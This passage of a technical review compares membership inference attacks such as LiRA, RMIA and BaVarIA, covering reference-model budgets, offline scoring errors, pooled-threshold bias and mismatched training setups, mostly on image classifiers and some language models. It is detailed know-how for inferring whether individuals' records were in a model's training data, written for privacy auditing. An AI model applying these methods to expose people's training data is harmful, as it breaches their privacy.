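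Pr(x) ≈ ½ × [(1 + a) × OUT mean + (1 − a)].

With a = 0.2 and an OUT mean of 0.50, the estimated IN mean is 0.90 and Pr(x) is 0.70, as in the worked example. For the very strange record, the correction raises Pr(x) from 0.02 to 0.41, and the ratio drops from 5 to 0.24. This moves the record, a non-member, from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

To choose a, Zarifzadeh and colleagues treat one existing model as the target, attack it with another, and keep the value that gives the highest AUC. If they have only one reference model, they attack that model and use the real target as the reference. They chose 0.3 for CIFAR-10, 0.6 for CIFAR-100, 0.2 for Purchase-100, and 1, which applies no correction, for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the AUC is up to 5.5% lower at a = 1 than at smaller values, but it hardly changes below 0.5, so a rough choice in that range is good enough.

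The RMIA pseudo-code applies the correction only to x. For population records, it uses a plain average over the reference models, on the assumption that half of these models trained on each record.

### Choosing γ and the number of population records

With γ = 1, the score is the rank of x among the population records, expressed as a fraction. A non-member drawn from the same distribution is equally likely to land at any rank, so about 1% of non-members score 0.99 or more. The false-positive rate at threshold β is therefore about 1 − β, which Zarifzadeh and colleagues confirm on CIFAR-10. An attacker using LiRA's likelihood ratio has no such direct way to set a threshold.

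The rank can only be as fine as the number of population records allows. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, put the requirement at one divided by the lowest FPR of interest, or 10,000 records for an FPR of 0.01%. On CIFAR-10, Zarifzadeh and colleagues needed far fewer:

| Population records | AUC | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
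|---|---|---|
| 25 | 58.7% | 1.3% |
| 250 | 64.9% | 2.2% |
| 2,500 | 68.3% | 2.3% |
| 25,000 | 69.2% | 2.3% |

The likely reason is that they set γ to 2, not 1. With γ = 1 and 25 population records, about one non-member in 26 would have a higher ratio than all of them and get a perfect score, so no threshold could bring the FPR below about 4%. With γ = 2, a perfect score requires a ratio twice as high as every population record's. Far fewer non-members reach that, so a perfect score is already strong evidence of membership. This setting probably also explains the low AUC in the first row. An ordinary record has a ratio near 1, which is twice as high only as ratios below 0.5. Those are rare among population records, so with 25 of them many records tie at or near zero.

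Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that results on CIFAR-10 barely depend on γ unless it is very high, but this does not hold for every kind of model. When Hayes and colleagues attacked a small language model with 10,000 population records, the TPR at an FPR of 0.01% fell to zero once γ reached 1.1. Presumably the ratios there are so close to 1 that hardly any record's ratio exceeds another's by 10%. Raising the number of population records to 300,000 restored a usable TPR at similar values of γ. An auditor should therefore check γ = 2 from the image experiments before reusing it, and can do this the way Lassila and colleagues tune offline RMIA, by using one reference model as the target.

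### Is LiRA an average-case version of RMIA?

Zarifzadeh and colleagues argue that LiRA is related to their test but weaker, for two reasons. First, LiRA compares "trained with x" against "trained without x", which averages over all the possible replacements for x, while RMIA tests x against each of them. They say this averaging reduces LiRA's power. Second, LiRA does not use population records, so the attacker cannot tell whether a given ratio is unusually large. In a footnote they add that if the OUT models come from the whole population, LiRA's score equals Pr(x | model)/Pr(x), the confidence ratio of x alone.

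They are right that LiRA averages. It computes the probability of the target model given that x is a non-member as the average of Pr(model | z) over all z. But this does not seem to be a weakness in the membership game. When the challenger hands over a non-member there, a random record did take its place, so the average is the exact probability under that hypothesis. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test can beat a threshold on the resulting ratio, so an attacker who could compute every probability exactly would gain nothing by counting wins against individual z. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, a simplified model of fine-tuning in which the score is exactly Gaussian and LiRA with infinitely many reference models is the optimal attack.

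The second reason fails too, at least as an explanation of better ROC curves. All records under test face the same population records, so the one with the higher confidence ratio beats at least as many of them. The comparison can create ties, but it can never reverse the order of two records. Lassila and colleagues prove the point for γ = 1. They show that RMIA then has the same ROC curve as their own attack, BASE, which uses no population records and scores x by

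log(p of the target) − log(mean p of the reference models),

plus a constant. This is the logarithm of the confidence ratio. When they ran both online attacks on graph neural networks, the results were nearly identical. Hayes and colleagues also tried RMIA without population records and got a similar AUC. At very low FPR this version even had an advantage over RMIA with 10,000 of them, because its scores were not limited to 10,001 possible values.

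Dividing by Pr(x) already reduces the ambiguity between easy non-members and hard members. Population records are useful because they give the threshold a known meaning. If the target is twice as confident as the reference models on everything, all the ratios double and every score stays the same. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference*, a 2026 paper, still gives the original explanation, which attributes the reduced ambiguity to the comparison with population records.

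An experiment by Zarifzadeh and colleagues suggests that RMIA's advantage with few reference models comes instead from how it estimates the ratio. They built a second version of RMIA that computes the pairwise ratio by fitting Gaussians to the models' outputs, much as LiRA does. With 64 reference models, the Gaussian version was slightly better. With four, the ordinary version was better on every dataset, and its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 6.6% higher. RMIA estimates only one mean for each record, while LiRA needs two means and two variances, which cannot be estimated reliably from a handful of models.

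The saving loses information, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose every IN model gives a record 0.98 and every OUT model gives it 0.42. A target that gives it 0.98 has almost certainly trained on it. Now suppose half of the models give a second record 0.98 and the other half give it 0.42, regardless of which ones trained on it. A target output of 0.98 is then no evidence about membership. Both records have a reference mean of 0.70 and a confidence ratio of 1.40, so online RMIA cannot distinguish them. LiRA can, if there are enough reference models to estimate the IN and OUT outputs separately.

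### Results with 254 reference models

By this argument, LiRA should catch up with RMIA as the number of reference models grows, and it does. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran both online attacks with 127 IN and 127 OUT models and averaged the results over ten targets. On the image datasets, both attacks queried 18 augmented copies. RMIA combines copies by majority vote, so x beats z if more than half of x's copies do. CINIC-10 is a larger image dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

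| | AUC, LiRA | AUC, RMIA | TPR at 0.01% FPR, LiRA | TPR at 0.01% FPR, RMIA | TPR at zero FPR, LiRA | TPR at zero FPR, RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72.04% | 72.25% | 3.39% | 4.31% | 2.01% | 3.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.48% | 91.01% | 10.85% | 11.35% | 7.13% | 7.78% |
| CINIC-10 | 82.44% | 82.70% | 4.43% | 6.77% | 2.92% | 4.43% |
| Purchase-100 | 83.23% | 83.90% | 1.99% | 2.56% | 0.82% | 1.29% |

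The two attacks' AUCs are almost equal, and LiRA's is higher on CIFAR-100, which contradicts the paper's statement that RMIA "strictly dominates LiRA" along the whole curve. RMIA's advantage is at the strictest thresholds, where it finds about 50% more members than LiRA on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10.

These last columns need some caution because at zero FPR the threshold sits just above the highest-scoring non-member, so the result depends on a single record out of about 25,000. On CIFAR-100, the two attacks are 0.65 points apart, but their standard deviations across targets are 2.2 and 3.0 points. Such variation would not easily produce the gap on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found a related problem with LiRA, which flags rather different sets of records from one run to the next at extremely low FPR, although its overall ranking stays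 informative.

Augmented copies help both attacks about equally. On CIFAR-10, going from one query to 18 raised RMIA's AUC from 69.2% to 72.3% and LiRA's from 68.9% to 72.0%.

### Evidence that LiRA is stronger

Other groups have found that LiRA outperforms RMIA when many reference models are available. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, attacked the same type of network on CIFAR-10 and measured TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, a metric that Zarifzadeh and colleagues do not report.

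| Reference models | AUC, LiRA | AUC, RMIA | TPR at 0.1% FPR, LiRA | TPR at 0.1% FPR, RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 74% | 69% | 9.7% | 5.0% |
| 64 | 73% | 69% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| 16 | 69% | 67% | 4.6% | 4.5% |

LiRA keeps improving as reference models are added, while RMIA gains almost nothing after 16. With the full set of models, LiRA flagged about 93% of the members that at least one of LiRA, RMIA and Attack R could identify. Attack R is an older offline attack by Ye and colleagues that scores a record by the share of reference models less confident about it than the target is. LiRA missed the other 7%, which is a reason to run more than one attack in an audit that has to find every exposed record.

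The gap is wider on fine-tuned models. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) tests vision transformers with only the last layer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. In one setting with 128 reference models, LiRA found 17% of members at an FPR of 0.1% and RMIA found 6%. At an FPR of 10%, LiRA found 59% and RMIA found 19%. Tobaben and colleagues fine-tuned similar models on several image datasets and attacked them with 256 reference models. They describe RMIA as less stable than LiRA, especially at low FPR.

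Hayes and colleagues also found that LiRA did better than RMIA on a language model with 140 million parameters, where LiRA had an AUC of 67.8% with 64 reference models and RMIA had 65.8%. On a smaller model with 128 reference models, the two had similar AUCs, but LiRA was better at low FPR even when RMIA had 300,000 population records.

*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) reports that many researchers regard LiRA as the closest practical approximation to a record's true vulnerability. It describes RMIA as comparably powerful with far fewer models.

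### Why the comparisons disagree

The gap Pollock and colleagues found between LiRA and RMIA probably comes partly from the number of queries. They gave LiRA each image and its mirror image, but mention no copies for RMIA. Their AUC of 69% for RMIA matches the 69.2% that Zarifzadeh and colleagues got with a single query, not the 71.5% they got with two. The extra query cannot explain the whole gap, though. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, adding the mirror image raised LiRA's TPR by about a third. If it helped as much here, LiRA would still find about 7% of members without it, compared with RMIA's 5%.

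The two CIFAR-10 studies also never compare the attacks at the same low FPR. LiRA could be ahead at 0.1% and behind at 0.01%, since the stricter threshold depends on the far tails of its Gaussians, where the fit is least reliable. But LiRA stayed ahead on language models at very low FPR, which does not fit this pattern.

How closely the outputs follow a Gaussian distribution may matter more. Lassila and colleagues ran LiRA with many reference models on graph neural networks. It performed very well on two small citation datasets but improved much less on Flickr and Pubmed. They attribute the difference to how well the Gaussian assumption holds. LiRA's large lead on models with only the last layer fine-tuned is not surprising, because fine-tuning only that layer resembles the simplified model in which LiRA is optimal.

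In the language-model comparison, Hayes and colleagues generally used the loss as the signal because it worked better for LiRA than the logits did. But RMIA's derivation requires a probability, and Bayes' rule does not produce a ratio of two losses. If they also used the loss for RMIA, they may have put RMIA at a disadvantage.

On balance, an auditor with a hundred or more well-matched reference models should run LiRA, and can add RMIA with almost no extra computation because it uses the same models. The evidence for RMIA at this scale comes mainly from its inventors and concerns extremely low FPRs. Several groups found that LiRA performed better across different kinds of models, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this result.

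### The dispute over offline LiRA

In Carlini and colleagues' main experiments, running LiRA offline reduced its TPR by at most a fifth. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the published code and got much weaker results. They cite earlier papers by Ye and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues that show the same discrepancy.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, LiRA's AUC fell from 72.0% online to 55.2% offline with 127 OUT models, and its TPR at an FPR of 0.01% fell from 3.4% to 1.4%. On CIFAR-100, the TPR fell from 10.9% to 2.5%. RMIA's AUC on CIFAR-10 was nearly the same in both settings, at 72.3% online and 71.7% offline. Hayes and colleagues also found that offline RMIA outperformed offline LiRA on a language model, both in AUC and at low FPR, even though they set a = 1, which leaves out the correction for missing IN models.

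In Brännvall's experiments, which showed no such collapse, LiRA also lost only about a fifth of its TPR at an FPR of 1%. The threshold may explain some of the disagreement, since the largest losses in TPR appear at FPRs ten to a hundred times lower. But it does not explain an AUC of 55.2%, which is lower than even the LOSS attack's 58.2% on the same targets.

A possible cause is a confusion between tail probability and density. Carlini and colleagues define the offline score with a tail probability, so only unusually *high* confidence counts as evidence of membership. Hayes and colleagues also call their version one-sided, but the formula they print is one minus the OUT distribution's density at the target's output. That density is low far from the mean on either side. For the odd dog of the previous section, whose OUT models have a mean φ of 1.5 and a variance of 1, target outputs of −1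 and 4 have the same density. A score based on density would therefore be the same for both, even though an output of −1 is strong evidence that the dog was *not* in the training set. This error would pull the AUC towards 50%, but none of these papers tests whether it is the cause.

Anyone using an offline LiRA tool should check which of the two quantities it computes and compare its AUC with that of the LOSS attack before relying on it. Papers that use offline LiRA as a baseline need the same check, because beating a version that does worse than LOSS is very weak evidence that an attack is good.

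## How many reference models to train

Almost all the compute for LiRA or RMIA goes into training the reference models. LiRA needs about 64 to work close to its best. RMIA reaches nearly its full AUC with one to four, although at very low FPR it finds far fewer members than it would with more models. These numbers apply only if the attacker knows the training setup, because searching for unknown hyperparameters requires training additional models.

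### Why LiRA struggles with a few models

With eight models, the online attack estimates each mean and variance from four values, which give a rough estimate of the mean and a very poor one of the variance. If the values are Gaussian, the estimated variance has a 95% chance of being between 7% and 312% of the true variance. With 32 values in each group, the range narrows to between 57% and 156%, and with 128 values to between 77% and 126%.

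These errors matter most at low FPR. The odd dog from the LiRA example had an OUT mean of 1.5, an IN mean of 4 and variances of 1, so a target output of φ = 3 would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. If the dog's four OUT values happen to lie close together and the attacker estimates an OUT variance of 0.1, the ratio rises to about 15,000, even if the dog was not in the target's training data. With four values, about 4% of records get an underestimate at least this bad. A few such inflated ratios fill the top of the ranking, so an auditor who wants to flag only 0.1% of non-members has to set the threshold above the scores of most members.

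### LiRA with a global variance

Carlini and colleagues found that the online attack's TPR on CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 0.1%, improves little beyond 64 reference models and falls quickly below 64. To improve the attack when there are few models, they also tested a version that estimates two means for each record but uses the same two variances for all records. One variance comes from the reference models' outputs on all their members, and the other from their outputs on all their non-members.

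With fewer than 64 models, this global variance works better than a separate variance for each record. With more, it works slightly worse, lowering the TPR from 8.4% to 7.9% at 1,024 models. The 8.4% is no higher than the TPR in the main experiments, which used only 256 models. In Brännvall's results with eight models, at an FPR of 1%, the global variance raises the share of members found from 2.7% to 9.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 8.6% to 29.4% on CIFAR-100.

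The published LiRA code switches to a global variance by default when either group has fewer than about 32 values. An auditor using another tool should check whether it does the same. The choice of variance depends on the size of the smaller group, not the total number of models. When Carlini and colleagues attacked public classifiers with 256 reference models, each record had only 43 OUT models on average, and a global variance worked best.

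### RMIA with one to four models

RMIA avoids the problem because it doesn't estimate variances. Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared the attacks using very few reference models and averaged the results over ten targets. The last two rows show the same attacks with many reference models.

| Reference models | Attack | CIFAR-10, AUC | CIFAR-10, TPR at 0.01% FPR | CIFAR-100, AUC | CIFAR-100, TPR at 0.01% FPR |
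|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LiRA, offline | 53.2% | 0.5% | 69.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | RMIA, offline | 68.6% | 1.2% | 87.2% | 2.1% |
| 2 | LiRA, online | 64.0% | 0.8% | 84.6% | 1.2% |
| 2 | RMIA, offline | 70.1% | 1.7% | 88.9% | 4.9% |
| 4 | LiRA, online | 67.0% | 1.4% | 87.8% | 3.6% |
| 4 | RMIA, offline | 71.0% | 2.9% | 89.8% | 7.1% |
| 127 | RMIA, offline | 71.7% | 4.2% | 90.6% | 11.5% |
| 254 | LiRA, online | 72.0% | 3.4% | 91.5% | 10.9% |

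The gap of 15 points or more with one reference model makes RMIA look better than it is, because offline LiRA does worse than even the LOSS attack in these tests. Online LiRA is a fairer comparison. With four reference models, RMIA's AUC is 4 points higher than online LiRA's on CIFAR-10 and 2 points higher on CIFAR-100, and RMIA finds about twice as many members at an FPR of 0.01%, even though it runs offline.

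Training more reference models improves RMIA's TPR at low FPR much more than its AUC. On CIFAR-10, going from one reference model to 127 raises the AUC by only 3 points but more than triples the TPR at an FPR of 0.01%. On CIFAR-100, that TPR rises more than fivefold. One reference model is therefore enough for an audit that only has to show that a model leaks, but finding the exposed records requires more of them.

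The pattern also holds on ImageNet, where each model takes much longer to train. With one reference model, RMIA has an AUC of 72.2% and finds 0.06% of members at an FPR of 0.01%. With four, it has an AUC of 75.0% and finds 0.45%.

### Placing RMIA and LiRA on one scale

Brännvall shows that LiRA and RMIA are versions of the same likelihood ratio, and that they differ in how many numbers the attacker estimates for each record. The full Gaussian ratio uses two means and two variances. If the IN and OUT variances are equal, its logarithm simplifies to

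log Λ = (μ_in − μ_out) / σ² × (φ − midpoint),

where the midpoint lies halfway between the two means. The first factor says how much weight this record's evidence deserves, and the second says how far the target's output lies towards the IN side.

Dropping more detail gives simpler attacks. If all records share one variance, σ² no longer affects the ranking, and the weight is the gap between the means. If the gap is instead proportional to the variance, every record has the same weight, and the score is the target's output minus a single centre. Applied to the loss with a suitable centre, this is Lassila and colleagues' BASE attack, which has the same ROC curve as RMIA with γ = 1.

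Brännvall calls the four versions BASE1 to BASE4 and tests them on 12 combinations of dataset and architecture, six with images and six with tabular data. The table gives the average TPR at an FPR of 1%, with all attacks run online.

| Attack | Estimated for each record | 8 models | 64 models | 254 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASE1 (RMIA) | One centre | 15.7% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| BASE2 | Two means | 19.4% | 23.9% | 24.5% |
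| BASE3 | Two means, one variance | 16.0% | 26.5% | 27.7% |
| BASE4 (LiRA without a global variance) | Two means, two variances | 7.1% | 26.6% | 28.3% |

BASE4 goes from last to first as the number of reference models grows, and the order changes somewhere between 32 and 64. Brännvall therefore recommends simple attacks with few models and complex ones with many.

The rule needs a qualification because, with eight models, the published LiRA code would switch to a global variance, but BASE4 does not. With that switch, LiRA finds 20.6% of members on average, compared with 15.7% for RMIA. It is ahead in eight of the 12 cases and level in one. So RMIA's advantage with few models may not extend to eight when the attacker can work online and accept an FPR of 1%. This does not contradict the results of Zarifzadeh and colleagues, whose low-budget comparison used at most four models and a much stricter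 FPR.

RMIA also does better when the signal is weak. Brännvall retrained four of the models with DP-SGD, which provides differential privacy by limiting each record's influence on an update and adding random noise. As the noise increased, RMIA gradually overtook LiRA. At the highest noise level, with ε between 5.7 and 8.9, RMIA found 1.2% to 1.5% of members at an FPR of 1%, while LiRA found 0.9% to 1.2%. Neither did much better than guessing, but an auditor testing a model trained with DP-SGD should run both.

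### BaVarIA: a variance that adapts to the number of models

LiRA uses a global variance when each group has fewer than 32 values, and only the record's own variance from 32 upward. This abrupt switch makes LiRA's TPR jump when the number of models goes from 32 to 64. Brännvall's attack, BaVarIA (Bayesian variance inference attack), combines the two variances and gives more weight to the record's own values as they accumulate.

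It starts from a prior, an assumption about a record's mean and variance before the attacker looks at that record. There is one prior for the IN group and one for the OUT group, and both have the same form, called normal-inverse-gamma:

- The variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale equal to the global variance. Its expected value is then the global variance.
- Given σ², the mean follows a Gaussian centred on the global mean, with variance σ². This gives the global mean the weight of one observation.

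The attacker then updates the prior with the record's n values. Let z̄ be their mean and S the sum of their squared deviations from it. With these settings, the updated estimate of the variance is

v = [2 × global variance + S + n/(n+1) × (z̄ − global mean)²] / (n + 2).

The last term widens the estimate for records with unusual outputs. The rest of the formula treats the global variance as two extra observations. The global variance has a weight of one third when the group has four values and less than 2% when it has 128, at which point BaVarIA becomes practically identical to LiRA.

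For the dog with the estimated OUT variance of 0.1, S is 0.3. If the global variance is 1 and the global mean is also 1.5, then v = 2.3/6 ≈ 0.38. The likelihood ratio at φ = 3 falls from about 15,000 to about 7. The ratio is still too high, but the dog no longer outranks every real member.

BaVarIA has two versions. BaVarIA-n puts v into LiRA's Gaussian formula and leaves the means as they are. BaVarIA-t replaces each Gaussian with the distribution that the updated prior predicts for the next model's output. This is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails, and it has

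- n + 4 degrees of freedom (the fewer, the heavier the tails),
- its centre at (global mean + n × z̄) / (n + 1), and
- a squared scale of v × (n+2)² / [(n+1)(n+4)].

The heavier tails of BaVarIA-t account for the attacker's uncertainty about the mean and variance. They improve the overall ranking but make it harder to distinguish strong evidence from very strong evidence. With four reference models, BaVarIA-t raises the average AUC by 0.9 points compared with LiRA but lowers the TPR at an FPR of 1% by 1.6 points. BaVarIA-n raises that TPR by 0.3 points, so it is the better choice for an audit at low FPR.

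BaVarIA's gains over LiRA are small in the online setting. BaVarIA-n makes its largest gain at 32 models, just before the switch, where it raises the average TPR at an FPR of 1% by 1.8 points. At 64 models, it beats LiRA in all 12 cases, but by less than a point in each. At eight models, BaVarIA-n averages 21.4% and LiRA 20.6%, and LiRA is ahead in about half of the cases. On a separate collection of models trained without augmentation or dropout, neither version of BaVarIA improved on LiRA at low FPR with eight models.

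BaVarIA improves on LiRA more in the offline setting, because its prior supplies the IN distribution that offline LiRA lacks. At 64 models, it beats offline LiRA in ten of the 12 cases, by up to 8.3 points, and the advantage persists with more models. It does worse in the two CIFAR-10 cases, by 1.4 and 0.7 points. BaVarIA uses the same reference models as LiRA and takes about as long to compute, so an auditor can try both with little extra effort.

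### Attacks that train fewer models or none

Ordinary reference models are independent of the target. Each one shows how a model with the same training setup might behave, so it takes many of them to describe the target. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead train a small number of models to copy the target's behaviour. They report that their attack clearly outperforms earlier ones with less than 5% of the computation.

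Brännvall found that the main version of the imitative attack's scoring rule is equivalent to BASE2. The improvement therefore comes from the way Du and colleagues train the models, and an auditor could combine that training with a different score. The attacker still needs records to train on, access to the target's outputs and an architecture for the imitations. New imitations also have to be trained for each target, whereas ordinary reference models can be reused for every target with the same training setup. If imitating one target takes 5% of the compute needed to train the reference models, imitating twenty would take as much compute as training the reference models once.

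Quantile regression, which Bertran and colleagues proposed in 2023, requires no reference models. The attacker queries the target on many records known to be non-members, then trains a separate model to predict, from a record's content, the confidence that only a chosen share of similar non-members, such as 0.1%, would exceed. If the target's confidence in the tested record is higher than this prediction, the attacker labels the record a member. As *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* explains, this gives each record its own threshold, whereas the LOSS attack uses the same threshold for every record.

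The method requires no knowledge of the target's architecture or training, only its outputs and a large set of non-members from the right distribution. But it can learn only how difficult a kind of record is, so two photographs that look equally difficult get the same threshold, even if models trained without them reliably get one right and the other wrong.

In the tests by Zarifzadeh and colleagues, quantile regression had an AUC of 61.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for LOSS and 68.6% for RMIA with one reference model. It did better on ImageNet, where its AUC of 70.8% beat online LiRA with two reference models (67.6%) and came close to RMIA with one (72.2%). It also takes more compute than it may seem to, because the attacker has to train several models to choose the method's settings and then one for each FPR of interest.

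An attacker can also avoid training reference models by querying the target on similar records, or neighbours, and checking whether it is unusually confident about the record under test. The attacker doesn't need to know the training setup, but must be able to find or make suitable neighbours, which is easier for photographs than for hospital records. If training on the half-hidden frog also makes the model more confident about similar photographs, the frog will stand out less from them, which weakens the signal.

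### Reusing one pool of models

The number of reference models determines how good each score is. To measure how often the scores are right, auditors usually let models from one pool take turns as the target, as in Brännvall's experiments, because training separate references for every target would take a lot of compute. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* uses every model in its pool as the target in turn and reports the mean and variation across targets, since a single target might be unusually easy or hard to attack.

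*On Reliability of Efficient Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan et al., 2026) identifies two problems with this shortcut, both of which make models look more vulnerable than they are.

The first arises when the auditor pools the scores of all records and all targets and sets one threshold. To measure the TPR for a single record reliably, Jälkö and colleagues advise using at least 10/FPR target models, which is 10,000 for an FPR of 0.1%. At six minutes per model, that would take about six weeks of computing. Pooling many records gives enough scores from far fewer models.

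But the FPR of the pooled list is an average over records. At an overall FPR of 0.1%, some records may have a rate of 0.5% and others almost none. In the earlier batch of dog-like and truck-like records, a single threshold found 18% of members instead of 14% because nearly all its false positives were dog-like records.

Jälkö and colleagues tested how much this matters using up to 4,096 copies of TabPFN, a model for tabular data, on census and credit records. The pooled TPR was consistently higher than the average TPR of individual records at the same FPR. Their remedy is to convert each output before pooling:

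standardised output = (φ − OUT mean) / OUT standard deviation,

with the sign reversed if training on the record lowers its confidence. Non-members then follow the same distribution for every record, so one threshold gives each of them about the same FPR. If the IN and OUT variances differ, the standardised test is somewhat weaker than the likelihood ratio, and its result is a lower bound on the true average.

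They conclude that ordinary pooling is unreliable for auditing differential privacy. This seems too strong when the auditor only wants to disprove a claimed guarantee. The ceiling TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ holds for each record at any threshold, so it also holds for the averages of the two rates. A pooled result that clearly exceeds it is still evidence against the claim. Pooling is more misleading for comparing two training methods, since one may look worse only because its false positives are spread less evenly.

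The second problem comes from drawing all the training sets from the same limited pool of records. If each set contains half the pool, any two sets share about half their records, so the models resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would. For a simple statistic such as an average, sampling theory gives the size of the effect:

measured variance ≈ true variance × (1 − N/N₊),

where N is the size of a training set and N₊ the size of the pool. Training on half the pool halves the variance. A simulation with 2,048 such averages confirmed this.

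For the odd dog, halving both variances would raise the estimated TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 28% to 67%. This is the worst case because it assumes that all the variation comes from the choice of training records. Usually some of it has other causes, such as random starting weights, and does not shrink. Dividing the whole variance by (1 − N/N₊) can then overcorrect, as Jälkö and colleagues found with TabPFN on the census data. They got closer by training models at two values of N/N₊ to separate the two parts of the variance, but this requires a second set of models.

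The bias grows as training sets take up more of the pool. An auditor who trains on 90% of the available records, to match a production model, could measure as little as a tenth of the true variance. The measured variance is still right for an attacker who already holds the whole pool and only has to work out which part the target trained on, but the result is too pessimistic for an outsider with different data from the same population.

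### What each budget costs in power

The table compares different numbers of reference models with online LiRA using 254. The rows for zero to four models use the results of Zarifzadeh and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with TPR at an FPR of 0.01%. The rows from eight models upwards use Brännvall's averages over 12 cases at an FPR of 1%, where performance losses tend to be smaller, so the two sets of rows are not directly comparable. All rows except the first, which needs no reference models, assume that these models match the target's training setup. For large language models, training even a few reference models can be infeasible.

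| Reference models | Method | Expected loss of power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Quantile regression | AUC 8 to 11 points lower; TPR about 98% lower |
| 1 | RMIA, offline | AUC 3 to 4 points lower; TPR 65% to 81% lower |
| 4 | RMIA, offline | AUC 1 to 2 points lower; TPR 14% to 35% lower |
| 8 | BaVarIA-n, or LiRA with a global variance, online | TPR about a quarter lower |
| 16 to 32 | BaVarIA-n, online | Between the losses at 8 and 64 models |
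| 64 | BaVarIA-n or LiRA, online | TPR 4% to 6% lower |
| 64, all OUT models | BaVarIA-n, offline | TPR about 13% lower |
| 254 | LiRA, online | Baseline |
| 1,024 | LiRA, online | No visible gain on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1% |

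## Guessing the architecture, augmentation or data wrongly

A mismatched reference model takes as much compute to train as a matched one. How much it weakens the attack depends on what the attacker guessed wrongly. On small image classifiers, the wrong optimizer hardly matters, and a closely related architecture weakens the attack only slightly. Using training data from another source does much more harm, and can reduce the number of members the attack finds at very low FPR by more than 90%.

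### How a mismatch changes the false-positive rate

The effect of a wrong guess is easiest to calculate for the offline Gaussian test. An attacker who wants an FPR of 0.1% sets the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above each record's estimated OUT mean. Suppose the target is slightly more confident than the reference models on records that neither has seen, so that its true OUT mean is half a standard deviation higher than the estimate. The threshold is then only 2.59 standard deviations above the true mean, and about 0.5% of non-members exceed it. If the estimate is too low by a full standard deviation, the FPR is about 1.8%, or 18 times what the attacker intended.

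In general,

actual FPR = Pr[Z > (3.09 − d) / r],

where Z follows a standard Gaussian, d is how far the true OUT mean lies above the estimate (in estimated standard deviations), and r is the true standard deviation divided by the estimated one. Errors in the spread matter too. If the mean is right but the true standard deviation is 20% larger than the estimate, the FPR is again about 0.5%.

A target that is *less* confident than the reference models causes the opposite error. If the true OUT mean is one standard deviation below the estimate, the FPR falls to about 0.002%, and the attack finds only 6% of members like the odd dog instead of 28%. An auditor could easily mistake this low detection rate for good privacy.

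If the error is the same number of standard deviations for every record, it can be corrected. The offline score depends only on how many standard deviations the target's output lies above the OUT mean, so adding one to that number for every record doesn't change the ranking. An auditor with some known non-members can raise the threshold from 3.09 to 4.09, and the attack will flag the same records as it would without the error.

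Errors that differ between records distort the ranking, and changing the threshold can't fix that. The table shows this for a batch in which every record resembles the odd dog, with an IN mean 2.5 standard deviations above its OUT mean. The calculation assumes that the mismatch shifts the outputs of members and non-members equally.

| Error in the estimated OUT mean | FPR at the original threshold | TPR after resetting the threshold to a true FPR of 0.1% |
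|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 28% |
| Half a standard deviation too low for every record | 0.5% | 28% |
| One standard deviation too low for every record | 1.8% | 28% |
| Zero on average, with a spread of half a standard deviation | 0.3% | 20% |
| Zero on average, with a spread of one standard deviation | 1.4% | 9% |

In the last two rows, the errors follow a Gaussian and add to the usual variation between models. When the errors have a spread of one, the combined standard deviation is √2, so the threshold has to rise to 4.37 to keep the FPR at 0.1%, and most members fall below it. The target and the reference models have the same average confidence in these rows, so comparing averages would not reveal the problem.

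A mismatch is less likely to give the wrong FPR in RMIA with γ = 1 than in LiRA, because it affects the population records as well as the records under test. If both sets of records come from the same distribution and the attacker computes their confidence ratios in the same way, the threshold still gives the intended FPR. But if the mismatch scrambles the ranking of the records, RMIA misses more members, just as LiRA does.

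Published tests of mismatch mostly report TPR at a fixed FPR, using a threshold that the researchers set knowing which examples are members. These tests therefore measure only how much mismatch worsens the ranking of examples. An outsider who sets LiRA's threshold from the reference models alone would also miss the intended FPR.

### Architecture, optimizer and augmentation

Carlini and colleagues tested wrong guesses on CIFAR-10, changing one part of the training setup at a time. They used the online attack with 64 reference models and a global variance, and measured TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

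The architecture experiments used three plain convolutional networks, with 16, 32 and 64 filters, and three wide residual networks, of widths 1, 2 and 10. The attack worked best when the attacker guessed the right architecture. Using a similar network, such as one of width 1 instead of width 2, made very little difference. In both families, the larger models were easier to attack.

They then fixed the architecture at width 10 and compared three optimizers: plain SGD, SGD with momentum, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Neither the developer's choice of optimizer nor the attacker's made much difference. This comparison does not settle how much the learning rate or batch size matters.

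Data augmentation mattered most. The four options were no augmentation, mirroring, mirroring with shifts, and mirroring with shifts and cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image. Models trained with stronger augmentation were harder to attack, which the paper attributes to less overfitting.

A wrong guess about augmentation hurts the attack in two ways, because the attacker uses the guess both to train the reference models and to choose which copies of an image to query. Querying the wrong copies could do substantial harm on its own, since LiRA with matched reference models would miss a third of the members it finds on CIFAR-10 if it didn't query augmented copies. The experiment does not separate the two effects, so it may overstate how sensitive the reference models are to augmentation.

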